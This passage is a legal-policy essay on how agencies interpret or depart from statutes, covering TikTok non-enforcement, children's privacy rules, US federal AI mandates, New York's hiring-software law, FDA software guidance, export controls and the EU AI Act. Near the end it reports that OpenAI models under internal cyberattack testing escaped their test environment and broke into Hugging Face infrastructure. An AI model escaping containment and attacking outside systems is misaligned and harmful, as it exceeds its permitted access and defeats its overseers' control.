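Bondi based her legal defense on the Constitution, writing that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the Act should not be read to limit his core powers in those areas. In his first order, Trump also said that the ban had begun one day before he took office, leaving him no time to assess its consequences.

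A new president might reasonably want a few weeks to review a law like this, but a year is hard to justify. Congress had already weighed the national security risk and decided how much extra time a president could have, and on what conditions. If a president's general responsibility for security is enough to set those conditions aside, they seem to serve little purpose.

The main scholarly criticism is that Trump claimed a power to excuse people from obeying the law. English kings once claimed a "dispensing power" of this kind, and Parliament condemned it in the Bill of Rights of 1689. In a 2014 article on enforcement discretion, the legal scholar Zachary Price had argued that presidents may set priorities and decline to pursue particular cases, but that they generally may not license violations in advance or suspend a law for a whole class of people. Bondi's letters come close to what he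 described. The government wasn't short of investigators either, since TikTok depended on a small number of well-known companies. (A later section discusses whether courts can do anything about non-enforcement.)

The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the ban took effect and about nine months after the latest deadline possible under the single extension. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX each took 15 percent of a new American joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the Act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The Act also ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on operating the recommendation algorithm. Under the deal, the new venture retrains that algorithm on American users' data, which may or may not be enough to meet that requirement. Congress left the president to decide whether a sale met the Act's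 conditions, and Trump had approved this one in his September 25 order.

Trump's supporters can fairly say that Congress wanted a sale more than a ban, and that his delay produced one. But Congress had relied on the threat of a ban to force a complete separation, and ByteDance negotiated for a year while Trump was suspending that threat.

### Adding to the children's privacy law

The Federal Trade Commission moved in the other direction with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. The Act requires websites and online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. Congress listed names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers as personal information, and let the commission add any other identifier that "permits the physical or online contacting of a specific individual".

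The commission's first rule, issued in 1999, counted the number in a cookie as personal information only if the website linked it to information that identified someone. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a browser. A revised rule that took effect in 2013 counted a cookie number, internet address or device serial number as personal information by itself if a company could use it to recognize a user over time and across different websites. Companies could still use these identifiers without consent for internal operations, such as keeping a site working. In 2025 the commission added biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, to its definition of personal information.

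Critics objected that a cookie identifies a browser, not a person, and that families share tablets. The commission answered that advertisers use these identifiers to reach a particular user. This interpretation stretches the phrase "specific individual" somewhat, but Congress had expressly asked the commission to decide which other identifiers qualified.

Another part of the 2013 rule is harder to defend. It made a children's website responsible for data that an advertising network collected through it, even if the website never received the data. The Act covers companies "on whose behalf" someone collects information. The commission reasoned that the network collects data on the site's behalf because the site benefits from the advertising. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought that a site with no access to the data did not fit the Act's words. The rule closed an obvious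 gap in the protection for parents, but Ohlhausen's reading is closer to the text.

### Who departed from the text

In Britain, responsibility was hard to assign. Ofcom had only advised, and Jones answered one question after another by citing its advice. When Baroness Penn pressed her, Jones conceded that it was "the Secretary of State's decision". In the United States, Trump was clearly responsible because he signed every order himself.

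Trump's TikTok orders departed furthest from a statute, but they were the hardest to challenge. Only the attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, and the companies that benefited from the orders had no reason to sue. Wikimedia, by contrast, could challenge the British regulations in court. Companies that disliked the children's privacy rule could comment on a draft and then challenge the final version, although Congress had invited the commission to add identifiers.

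A British minister can still set criteria that place services in Category 1 regardless of how many users they have, but only after Ofcom has done new research. A US attorney general who wanted to penalize companies for having carried TikTok in 2025 would first have to persuade a court that Bondi had no power to give up the government's claims.

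## What happened to the first American mandates on AI?

We cannot tell from the disputes over encryption, biotechnology and social media how often agencies depart from their instructions. For AI, there is one study that began with a full list. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) identified every instruction in three federal documents and tried to find out whether agencies had carried each one out. It counted 45, leaving out one whose deadline had not yet passed. The abstract reports that fewer than 40 percent could be verified as implemented. The line-by-line count in the appendix is lower, at 12 of 45, or 27 percent.

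### Forty-five instructions

Only one of the three documents is a statute. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress told a few central offices to help the rest of the government use AI well. The other two are executive orders signed by President Trump, one in 2019 on American leadership in AI and one in December 2020 on trustworthy AI in government. These orders contain 39 of the 45 instructions, so an agency that ignored one of those 39 was not departing from anything Congress had decided.

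| Source | Instructions | Verified as done | Not done | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order on AI leadership | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order on trustworthy AI | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The researchers searched public sources in October and November 2022. They could easily check an instruction to publish a report within 90 days, and they gave full credit for late work. An instruction to "consider" AI as a research priority was much harder to check, and they credited it only when public information strongly suggested that agencies were following it. When an instruction didn't require agencies to publish anything, the researchers usually marked the result as unknown.

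The results are unknown for 26 of the instructions, more than half the total, so "not verified" can't be read as "not done". The true rate could be anywhere from 27 percent, if agencies carried out none of those 26, to 84 percent, if they quietly carried out all of them. The study gives every instruction equal weight, though Lawrence and colleagues add that several of the missing items were important.

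The range is much tighter for the statute, where agencies had carried out either one or two of six instructions. The one clear success was a center of excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. All four instructions with a deadline failed:

- The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal job categories, owed Congress a plan for an AI job category by May 2021.
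- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, owed agencies guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021.
- Agencies had to publish plans for following that guidance by April 2022.
- The personnel office had to create the job category and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed by July 2022.

The third failure followed from the second, because agencies could not plan to follow guidance that did not exist. Two offices were responsible for all four failures.

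### Missing inventories

The 2020 order also told agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they used AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order may have covered, 168 had no uses listed in any inventory. Many of them may have had no AI to list, so Lawrence and colleagues looked at 49 that an earlier government-commissioned survey had found to be using machine learning. Of these, 23 (47 percent) had no inventory.

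Some of the published inventories left out well-known systems. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check travelers and runs a public website about it, but its parent department's inventory left it out. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported no relevant uses, although the earlier survey had found some.

Agencies with regulatory powers also had to publish plans for regulating AI. Only 5 of the 41 that the researchers considered likely to be covered had done so. The researchers had to guess which agencies the requirement covered because the White House committee responsible for naming them had published no names, and a committee member they asked did not answer. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that might let it regulate AI.

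Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a lack of capacity, made worse by vague instructions. Agencies had few people who understood AI, and in 2020 fewer than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs took government jobs, compared with 60 percent who went into industry. The researchers concede that other explanations are possible. For instance, officials may have doubted that the second order would last, since Trump signed it after losing an election.

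Attention seems to have mattered as well. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation of why they had none. An agency that can produce a list within months of embarrassing publicity could probably have produced one earlier. Producing a good list is harder. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that under its older name had criticized the 1989 encryption memorandum, examined 20 large agencies' inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It found 15 of them incomplete or inaccurate, and two listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Low priority better explains the missing inventories, while lack of expertise better explains many of the poor ones.

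### The record since 2022

The same audit found that large agencies had done somewhat better. Of 23 agencies, ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. Most of the problems were still in the central offices. OMB had not issued the guidance that Congress had wanted by October 2021, and the personnel office had not created the job category. The auditors also recommended that the White House science office tell agencies which of them had to write regulatory plans, but the office disagreed.

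OMB issued its guidance in March 2024, 29 months late. The guidance also implemented a broad executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. OMB thus issued it within five months of the order, after failing to do so in nearly three years under the statute. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the White House had already promised a draft in May 2023. But OMB could probably have written the guidance sooner, since it had published a memorandum on regulating AI in November 2020. The delay seems to have been a choice, or at least neglect. In May 2024, GAO noted that OMB had still not given agencies a template for their plans.

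The personnel office's delay is harder to explain. Deciding which jobs count as AI work takes some expertise, but it probably shouldn't take three years. By May 2024 the office had estimated and forecast the number of AI positions, but it had neither created a job category nor updated an existing one.

By July 2025, agencies had carried out only 4 of GAO's 35 recommendations, according to its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One of the four was for OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned AI policies. GAO had accepted Biden's executive order as the roadmap, but Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. GAO also counted 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or affected all of it. It did not check whether agencies had met them, so the report does not update the 2022 rate.

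Agencies have at least become better at publishing their uses of AI. OMB's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies labeled "high-impact" (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies reported uses, up from 21 in 2023, and the number of uses was about five times the 2023 total. Some of that growth comes from clearer reporting instructions.

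The inventories are weakest on high-impact uses, where they matter most. For these uses, agencies are supposed to report how they tested the system, what harm it might do, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Agencies left out some of the required information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already in use. As in 2022, a blank entry could mean that the agency skipped the safeguard or only that it failed to report it.

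### How much does the machine have to matter?

The high-impact label depends on how much an AI system contributes to a decision. OMB's memorandum of April 2025, which replaced the 2024 guidance, applies the label when a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. Brookings describes this as a change from a 2024 test covering systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) points out that the 2024 definition of systems affecting people's rights already referred to a principal basis, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

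Agencies did use the wording to remove the stricter label from some systems. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had the stricter label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Such a system can still matter a great deal. If software ranks a thousand tips and the agent who makes every decision reads only the top fifty, the ranking largely determines which tips go unread.

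The 2025 memorandum also changed agencies' duties to the public. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, note that it kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals but removed the duties to notify people and to let them opt out. Congress had not asked for those two protections in the 2020 Act, so removing them changed presidential policy without departing from the statute. It is less clear whether the changes on discrimination are consistent with the Act, which did require OMB to identify best practices for addressing discriminatory effects. According to Langevin, the new memorandum replaced active steps to prevent discrimination with a record of possible effects and a chance to appeal afterwards.

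OMB had already left a large gap in 2024 by exempting federal grants from its AI safeguards. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, searched 40,514 grant announcements from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only nine grant programs set any criteria or conditions specific to AI. Housing officials bought security cameras with federal anti-crime grants, and some then used facial recognition to track their tenants, which the grant terms did not forbid. Bateyko and Levy infer that the exemption was deliberate, because advocacy groups had asked OMB to cover grants and the administration's parallel policy on biological research did cover them. The 2025 memorandum kept the exemption.

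An agency's capacity is also partly a choice. The Biden administration began hiring several hundred AI specialists, and federal job listings that mentioned AI rose to 318 in 2024. The Trump administration then cut the federal workforce, and new employees were the easiest to dismiss. Brookings could not tell how many of the specialists left, but from the start of 2025 it found only 160 full-time listings that explicitly required AI expertise. An agency that can't complete its risk assessments in 2026 may have a real staff shortage that resulted from the decision to cut jobs.

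### New York City's law on hiring software

New York's city council also had to decide how much a tool must influence a decision before the law covers it, and its law applies to private companies. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The council defined the tools as software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

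The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explained that phrase in a rule it adopted in April 2023. Under the rule, software substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses its output to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person.

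Suppose an employer bases 40 percent of a candidate's mark on a software score, 40 percent on an interview and 20 percent on references. Under the rule, the software doesn't substantially assist the decision, because the interview counts for just as much. Most people would say that it does. The law would apply if the employer moved one percentage point from the interview to the software.

The department had to give "substantially" some meaning, and its rule still covers software that rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications. But "assist" is a weaker word than "replace", and the rule gives it very little effect. Lack of capacity doesn't explain this narrowing, since a broader definition would have been just as easy to write. The department also delayed enforcement modestly, from January to July 2023, while it finished the rule.

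The definition makes the law hard to check from outside. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because some use no such software and others may have decided that their managers rely on it too little for the law to apply. Employers make that judgment themselves and need not tell anyone, so a job applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

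The city department that enforces New York City's Local Law 144 can ask questions that outsiders cannot, but it seldom did. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025, found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's information line never reached the right place.

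Complaints are a poor way to detect violations here because candidates rarely know that software has scored them, and the employer may have failed to give them the notice that would tell them. Limited expertise probably explains part of the difference between one problem and 17, but the department itself chose to wait for complaints. Even perfect enforcement would have achieved less than the law's reputation suggests, because employers have to publish their audit results but don't have to fix a biased tool. Gaikwad and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the audit regime left remedies to other mechanisms.

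### Software that advises doctors

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some medical software from the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices. Under the act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or provide "recommendations" to a health professional. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she does not "rely primarily" on the software.

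In September 2022 the FDA published guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly. The agency reasoned that software offering a doctor several options was making recommendations, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment was giving a directive and remained a device. It took the same view of software that calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease, and of software that supported urgent decisions, for example by warning that a patient may be developing sepsis.

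The FDA was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgment, which may get worse when there is a single answer and little time. The concern is sensible and fits the fourth condition well, since a doctor with two minutes to act can review very little. But it fits the third condition badly, because a single answer still counts as a recommendation and Congress did not require a list. The FDA widened its own authority by narrowing an exemption, and a group of software developers petitioned it to withdraw the guidance.

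In January 2026 the FDA issued a looser version, although Congress had not changed the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Much of the loosening comes from choosing not to enforce the requirements, which the FDA can reverse more easily than a changed reading of the law.

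Officials in 2022 worried more about doctors trusting software too much, while their successors in 2026 gave more weight to the cost of reviewing it. Capacity had little to do with either version. The condition about medical images left officials far less choice. Both versions treat software that reads X-rays as a device because the wording Congress chose is hard to read any other way.

### Emerging technologies and export controls

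In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress called for a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and told the Commerce Department to control their export. Commerce started quickly, asking for comments in November 2018 on 14 broad fields, including AI, robotics and quantum computing.

Commerce never turned those fields into a general list. It added narrow controls one at a time, many of which other governments had already agreed to adopt. In January 2020, for example, it restricted a type of software that uses neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. In 2021 a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticized Commerce for failing to carry out Congress's instructions. The next year Commerce announced that it would stop distinguishing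 "emerging" from "foundational" technologies because doing so was slowing it down.

The charge of delay is weaker than it sounds, because Congress set no deadline for a list and asked for a continuing process. It also told officials to consider whether other countries were developing the same technology and whether controls would hurt American research. Those instructions favor narrow controls, since a ban on exporting "AI" in 2019 would have covered much ordinary software that buyers could get elsewhere. Still, Congress clearly expected more than a few narrow controls in several years.

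Commerce is a small regulator for such a large subject, and deciding which version of a technology is dangerous takes expertise. This lack of capacity may explain why it was slow to search for unknown future technologies, but not the order in which it chose to work. In October 2022, it used its general export powers, instead of the emerging-technology process, to issue sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Evidently it could act on a technical subject when the White House wanted it to.

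The chip controls left a gap because a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent time on one in a data center in another country. In a 2009 advisory opinion, Commerce had told cloud companies that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export, because the customer was using a machine that stayed where it was. That reading is close to the ordinary meaning of "export". But Commerce wrote it long before anyone trained large AI models in rented data centers, and the new technology had changed what it allowed.

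Commerce moved away from that position in stages. In October 2023 it asked the public how it might address remote access. In May 2025, while withdrawing a Biden-era rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, it warned that a company might need a license if it knew its chips would train AI models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit power over remote access. The vote suggests that many members doubted Commerce already had that power, although some may only have wanted to settle the question.

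The May 2025 warning concerned the chips and what their owners knew about their use, so it did not depend on treating the rental of computing time as an export. The same approach could also cover, for instance, advanced chips in any data center that supplies a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

Commerce chose to widen its control by issuing the warning, since nothing in the 2018 Act forced it to act when it did. Stretching its authority this way is easier to defend than redefining "export" would have been, because export law has long let officials restrict a product according to its final use. The difficult cases will involve chips already abroad. Commerce can easily attach a license condition to a chip before it leaves the United States, but a data center in Malaysia that lawfully bought its chips in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer in 2027 may not be exporting anything.

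## Is the EU AI Act being applied as its legislators intended?

Most early American mandates on AI either concerned the government's own use of it or relied on a power Congress had created for something else. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts safety duties directly on the companies that develop the most capable models. In 2025, some of the legislators who had negotiated the Act accused the European Commission, which enforces those duties, of letting companies treat part of them as optional. A year later, after a test at OpenAI went wrong, lawyers disagreed about whether the duties applied to models that no customer had used.

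### From the Act to the code of practice

The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and other developers can build it into many products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the market is its provider. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

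Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations.

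Several documents stand between those duties and what a company actually does.

| Document | Who writes it | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles of the Act | Parliament and Council | Set the duties | Binding |
| Recitals (the preamble) | Parliament and Council | Explain the articles | Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties |
| Delegated acts | Commission | Can change the 10²⁵ threshold or add benchmarks | Binding |
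| Guidelines | Commission | Set out how the Commission reads the Act | Not binding |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, for the Commission's AI Office | Lists measures that show compliance | Voluntary |

The Commission's reading of the Act matters more than its legal force suggests, because only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but also state that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that ignores the guidelines would therefore have to rely on winning in court.

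A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign must persuade the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign. Signatories would still owe any duty under the Act that the code leaves out, but the Commission is unlikely to pursue a company for omitting something the code describes as optional.

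Model providers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but legislators gave the Commission no power to fine them until a year later. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories of the code of practice who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The promise changed little, since the Office could not have fined them anyway. Legislators also gave providers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

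### Two numbers the Commission chose

Some of the guidelines fill gaps that legislators left. For instance, the Act sets no minimum size for a general-purpose model. Its preamble mentions models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and "a large amount of data". Under the guidelines, a model instead probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

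The two descriptions don't quite match. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10²³ operations only after about 17 trillion tokens. Training it on 1 trillion tokens, still a great deal of text, would take only 6 × 10²¹ operations, well short of the threshold. The Commission reduced this problem by treating the 10²³ figure as indicative, so a model below it can still count if it is general enough. Models near the threshold are also far too small to be the Act's main safety concern.

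The second number, the one-third threshold for modified models, matters more for safety. The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ to meet this indicator.

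The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold of one third of the original model's computing power. A developer can strip the safeguards from an openly available model with a tiny fraction of that power, which could greatly increase the risk. The Commission could still apply its underlying test and treat that developer as a provider, but a developer that looked only at the threshold would conclude it had no duties. The threshold is a questionable indicator, but it is hard to call it drift because it contradicts nothing the legislators had decided.

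### Which risks must companies assess?

Legislators defined systemic risk in Article 3(65), and the definition led to the first big dispute. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and be able to spread at scale. The examples in Recital 110 include harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

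*Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) compares three drafts of the code and shows that its drafters gradually moved away from some of these examples. The first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second no longer named disinformation but kept large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third, published in March 2025, listed risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration". Its official summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

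On March 25, eight of the Act's negotiators protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. They included Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for national governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. They wrote that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention" of their agreement, and that narrowing the law through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic". Benifei told Meyer that he saw pressure from the Trump administration, which was openly hostile to European technology rules. That is possible, but we cannot tell from the drafts why the experts changed them.

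The letter is right about the third draft, based on the Act's text. The definition itself includes fundamental rights, and the recital that explains it mentions democratic processes. A company can't comply with the Act while choosing to skip a whole kind of harm included in the definition.

The negotiators went further, arguing that once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its provider must assess all the risks it poses to rights and society, without any further test of severity. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But Article 3(65) sets further tests, including that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of advanced models. If a powerful model gave lower scores to job applicants with foreign names, a company could argue that this risk fails the test because much weaker models do the same. That argument would be much harder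 to make about a model that can hold persuasive political conversations with millions of voters, because the danger comes from its capabilities. Recital 110 mentions discriminatory content, which is a reason not to dismiss the hiring example too quickly, but the definition still requires someone to check whether the risk meets the test.

### What the final code did

The experts delivered the final code on July 10, 2025. It restored all five kinds of harm in the definition, including harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, as kinds that signatories must consider when they identify systemic risks. The company then decides which of the risks it has found are systemic. Four specific risks always count:

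- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

This fits the Act much better than the third draft did. A signatory has to look for risks to rights, and it can set one aside only if it concludes that the risk doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk. The four listed risks still get stronger treatment. A company must analyze how useful its model is to hackers, however serious it thinks the danger is. But if it wrongly decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk, it may never analyze discrimination in detail unless the AI Office notices the omission and challenges it. The European Commission has at least publicly committed to the view that systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights.

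Some of the negotiators were still unhappy. According to IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes to the code that removed public-transparency measures and weakened risk assessment. They complained that nobody had consulted the Parliament about the changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Axel Voss, one of the five, added that the code still narrowed the Act.

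Voss's charge was stronger against the March draft than against the final code, which no longer makes it optional for companies to assess a whole category of harm. The Act also offers less support for the complaint about transparency, because Article 55 requires companies to report incidents to the authorities but not to publish their safety plans. Nor does the Act give the Parliament a formal role in drafting the code. Still, if the companies saw the final text before the legislators did, the legislators had good reason to distrust the process.

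Two of the five protesters, Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the Parliament's working group on the Act, also welcomed the code. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they called it a practical framework that balanced industry's concerns with those of civil society. They acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, and they urged every provider to sign. In a separate statement, Benifei said the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had "obtained important concessions".

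These positions are compatible, since a legislator can think a compromise is worse than it should have been and still want companies to follow it. But it is hard to argue that the final code went against what the legislators had agreed when two of the people making that charge welcomed the code and recommended it to every company in the industry.

### The claim that the code went beyond the Act

Companies, by contrast, accused the drafters of going beyond the Act. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, argued that many of the proposed measures did so. Some of its objections are stronger than others.

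The paper's objection about copyright was well founded. The Act requires providers only to have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the paper objected that the draft would make them prove that they had complied. Its objection about outside evaluators also had some merit. Under the draft, evaluators could have asked for time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models, but the Act lets companies do the required testing internally.

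The paper's objection to a rule fixing the percentage of engineering hours spent on testing was sensible, but it wasn't really about the Act's scope. The paper warned that such a rule would lock in current methods when automated testing might soon do better. This supports choosing a better measure, since legislators told companies to evaluate models and left the details open.

The weakest objection was that the code should cover only the model, not the products developers build on it. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "use" as well as its development. A model connected to email and a web browser can do things that it can't do alone, so a provider that ignored these connections would miss a source of risk named in the Act.

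The Computer & Communications Industry Association made the same general complaint about the final code, calling it overly prescriptive and outside the Act's scope. A company that agrees can refuse to sign the voluntary code, as Meta did, and show compliance with the Act in another way. But if the code requires too little, people who might be harmed by a neglected risk can't opt out, and the AI Office will normally accept that a company following the code is following the law. So when a voluntary code departs from a statute, leaving something out is usually more serious than adding something.

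### Does the Act cover models that stay inside a company?

Developers often use a new model internally before selling it, and may never sell some models. The most worrying internal use is probably AI research, in which a company's best model helps build a better one. Whether the Act covers a model used only internally depends mostly on what "placing on the market" means, because this triggers most duties on model providers.

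Article 3 defines placing a model on the market as "first making available" the model on the Union market. A company makes a model available when it supplies it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", even if nobody pays. This suggests that someone outside the company receives the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, since it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a plain reading, a model that never leaves the laboratory has no provider, so it creates no duties.

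Under Recital 97, however, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only internally, that use is not essential to what the company offers to others, and people's rights are not affected. The Commission's guidelines reverse these conditions, treating a model as placed on the market when its internal use is essential to what the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the Union.

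The recital's exemption for some internal models doesn't strictly imply that the duties apply to all the others. A model outside the exemption might still escape them because nobody supplied it to anyone. But the exemption would have no purpose if internal models were never covered, so legislators must have thought that some would be. The Commission's reading gives the recital a purpose and is a reasonable way to reconcile two provisions that fit together badly.

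*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) tests several broader readings of the Act. One relies on the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity", which an EU regulation on deforestation defines to include goods that a trader uses in its own business. Under that definition, a company that lets its European staff use a model might be supplying it to itself. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market".

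He finds another argument more persuasive. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. A company can "put into service" a system for its "own use in the Union", with no customer involved. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Suppose a developer turns an unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives it to engineers in its Paris office. The developer has put a system into service for its own use, so it would have Article 55 duties for the model inside. Since a model can do little useful work until someone builds it into a system, this argument could bring most internal use in Europe under the Act.

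One weak point in this argument is that its decisive step relies on Recital 97. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that put *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo cites Court of Justice rulings that a recital can't override an article, though he uses them to reject a different argument. A court would have to decide whether Recital 97 merely explains "placing on the market" or adds a meaning that the articles leave out. Another weak point is that a company could try to avoid the Act by keeping a model away from its European staff.

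Two exemptions for research limit the Act further. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets this by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By that analogy, a model that researchers deliberately train to behave deceptively, in order to study deception, would be exempt, but an internal model that speeds up work on the next commercial release would not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service.

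Practicing lawyers tend to be more cautious. The law firm Weil advises that the Act generally doesn't apply to models used only internally, apart from the two exceptions in the guidelines. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, emphasizes those exceptions and warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

The purpose of the Act favors a broad reading, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it. A narrow reading could also have the odd result, as Pistillo notes, that the Act covered an internal system built on a modest, specialized model but not the most capable internal models. But legislators built the Act on product-safety law, which starts from the sale of a product, and they mentioned internal use explicitly where they wanted to include it. The best reading is probably that the duties cover an internal model once a company's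 products depend on it, but not while the company is still testing it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

That distinction mattered within weeks. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI used one of these models only internally.

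The exemption for testing applies only before a model is placed on the market, so it does not cover any model that OpenAI had already released in Europe. Under the guidelines, a model's life also begins with its main training run and continues through all later development and use, so the duties to manage risks and report serious incidents still apply to a released model when it is back in the laboratory.

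The internal model is a harder case, and OpenAI's duties could depend on how it was trained, which outsiders are unlikely to know. Under the guidelines, everything a company develops from one large training run counts as the same model. If OpenAI had made the internal model by further training one it already sold in Europe, the Commission would regard it as already on the market. If OpenAI had trained it from scratch, it would be a new model, and the Commission would have to find another way to apply the Act to it. The table applies this rule to four possible training histories.

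| What the company had done with the model before the test | Plain reading of the articles | The Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sold it in Europe | Covered | Covered |
| Developed it further from a model sold in Europe | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define where one model ends | Covered as the same model |
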